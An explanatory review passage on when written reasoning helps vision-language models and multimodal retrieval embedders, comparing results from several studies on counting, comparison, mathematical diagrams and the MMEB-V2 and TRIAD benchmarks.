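On 957 new comparison questions, the average accuracy of the eight small models rose from 72.4% to 83.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a much larger model, scored 82.8% when answering directly. The gain came from the 670 questions where the system could identify two objects. On the other 287, which ask about groups, it kept the direct answer.

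These descriptions are a kind of written reasoning, but they differ from an ordinary chain of thought. The model writes them before it receives the question, so it can't shape them to suit an answer. And when the decision is based only on the descriptions, a bias toward answering "same" or "different" is less likely to affect it.

The method depends on descriptions that contain everything the question needs. Song and colleagues had four models write a general description of every mathematical image and then answer from their descriptions alone. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy fell for all four, with Qwen3-VL-8B dropping from 77.5% to 68.9%. When they reasoned first, Qwen3-VL-8B still lost more than seven points, while InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B gained about one point. Some descriptions contained errors, and others left out the angle, label or length needed to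 answer the question.

Wu and Latecki tested the same InternVL3.5 and Qwen models, so the choice of models can't explain the opposite results. Two words are enough to compare the colours of a frisbee and a dress, but a general description of a diagram can run to several sentences and still omit the number needed to answer the question.

### Search models that barely need their reasoning

Written reasoning matters even less in some systems that search for images and videos. An embedder turns each query and each candidate into a vector, and the search returns the candidates whose vectors are most similar to the query's. A reasoning embedder writes a chain of thought before it produces the vector. Lee (2026), in *The Illusion of Test-Time Reasoning in Multimodal Retrieval*, tested five reasoning embedders on MMEB-V2, a standard benchmark, with and without their written reasoning.

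Written reasoning improved results only slightly. The gains came mainly from searches for videos or moments within them, and were statistically significant for three of the five models. Some of the improvement was unrelated to reasoning. The vectors shared a common offset, which favoured candidates that turn up often over the correct ones. Subtracting the average vector removed much of the gain from reasoning, which then remained significant for only two models.

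The embedding models did better when given a short text in place of their own reasoning, and this took much less computation. Lee found that the vector depends more on the original input than on the written reasoning, and attributes most of these models' advantage to their training. An overseer would learn little from reading this reasoning about why the system returned a particular image.

*TRIAD* (2026), another retrieval benchmark, reports more mixed results. On searches with added constraints, reasoning lowered UME-R1-7B's mean average precision by about 0.08 for both fashion and cars, but raised Embed-RL-2B's by 0.05 for fashion and 0.02 for cars. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and rewards ranking correct results near the top. UME-R1 reasoned only about the query, while Embed-RL also reasoned about the candidates, which may explain part of the difference.

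### Which differences explain the results

The tasks differ mainly in how much work remains after the model has read the image. In counting, the description is nearly the whole answer, so an object missing from the list is also missing from the total. A mathematics problem may depend on two or three numbers from the picture, followed by several steps that are easier to do in writing. Song and colleagues took most of their yes-or-no questions from mathematics benchmarks, so their gains agree with those that Jin, Zhu and colleagues found in mathematics. An embedder produces a vector rather than a conclusion, so it may benefit little from a chain of inferences.

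The effect of written reasoning also varies with model size. On logic and algorithmic puzzles, Jin, Zhu and colleagues found that larger models often gained from reasoning first and smaller ones often lost. By contrast, Nyandwi and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-VL outscored the ordinary version on MathVista by 18.3 points at 2 billion parameters but only 1.7 points at 32 billion. The thinking versions had different training as well as longer responses, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of writing.

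Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained on counting, where reasoning first had hurt ordinary models, but lost heavily on spatial relations, where it had helped them slightly. It also gained 10.5 points on questions that need outside knowledge, where ordinary models had lost 3.3. Neither the task nor the model's size explains these results. Its training may have taught it to check its lists, but the accuracy figures aren't enough to confirm this.

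It is also unclear when a model should still have access to the image as it answers. Removing the image helped in Wu and Latecki's comparisons but usually hurt performance on the mathematical images. The two cases differed in the type of description as well as the type of question. A test could have models first describe only the lengths, labels and angles that a mathematical question requires, then answer without the diagram. This would show whether incomplete descriptions caused the loss in performance.
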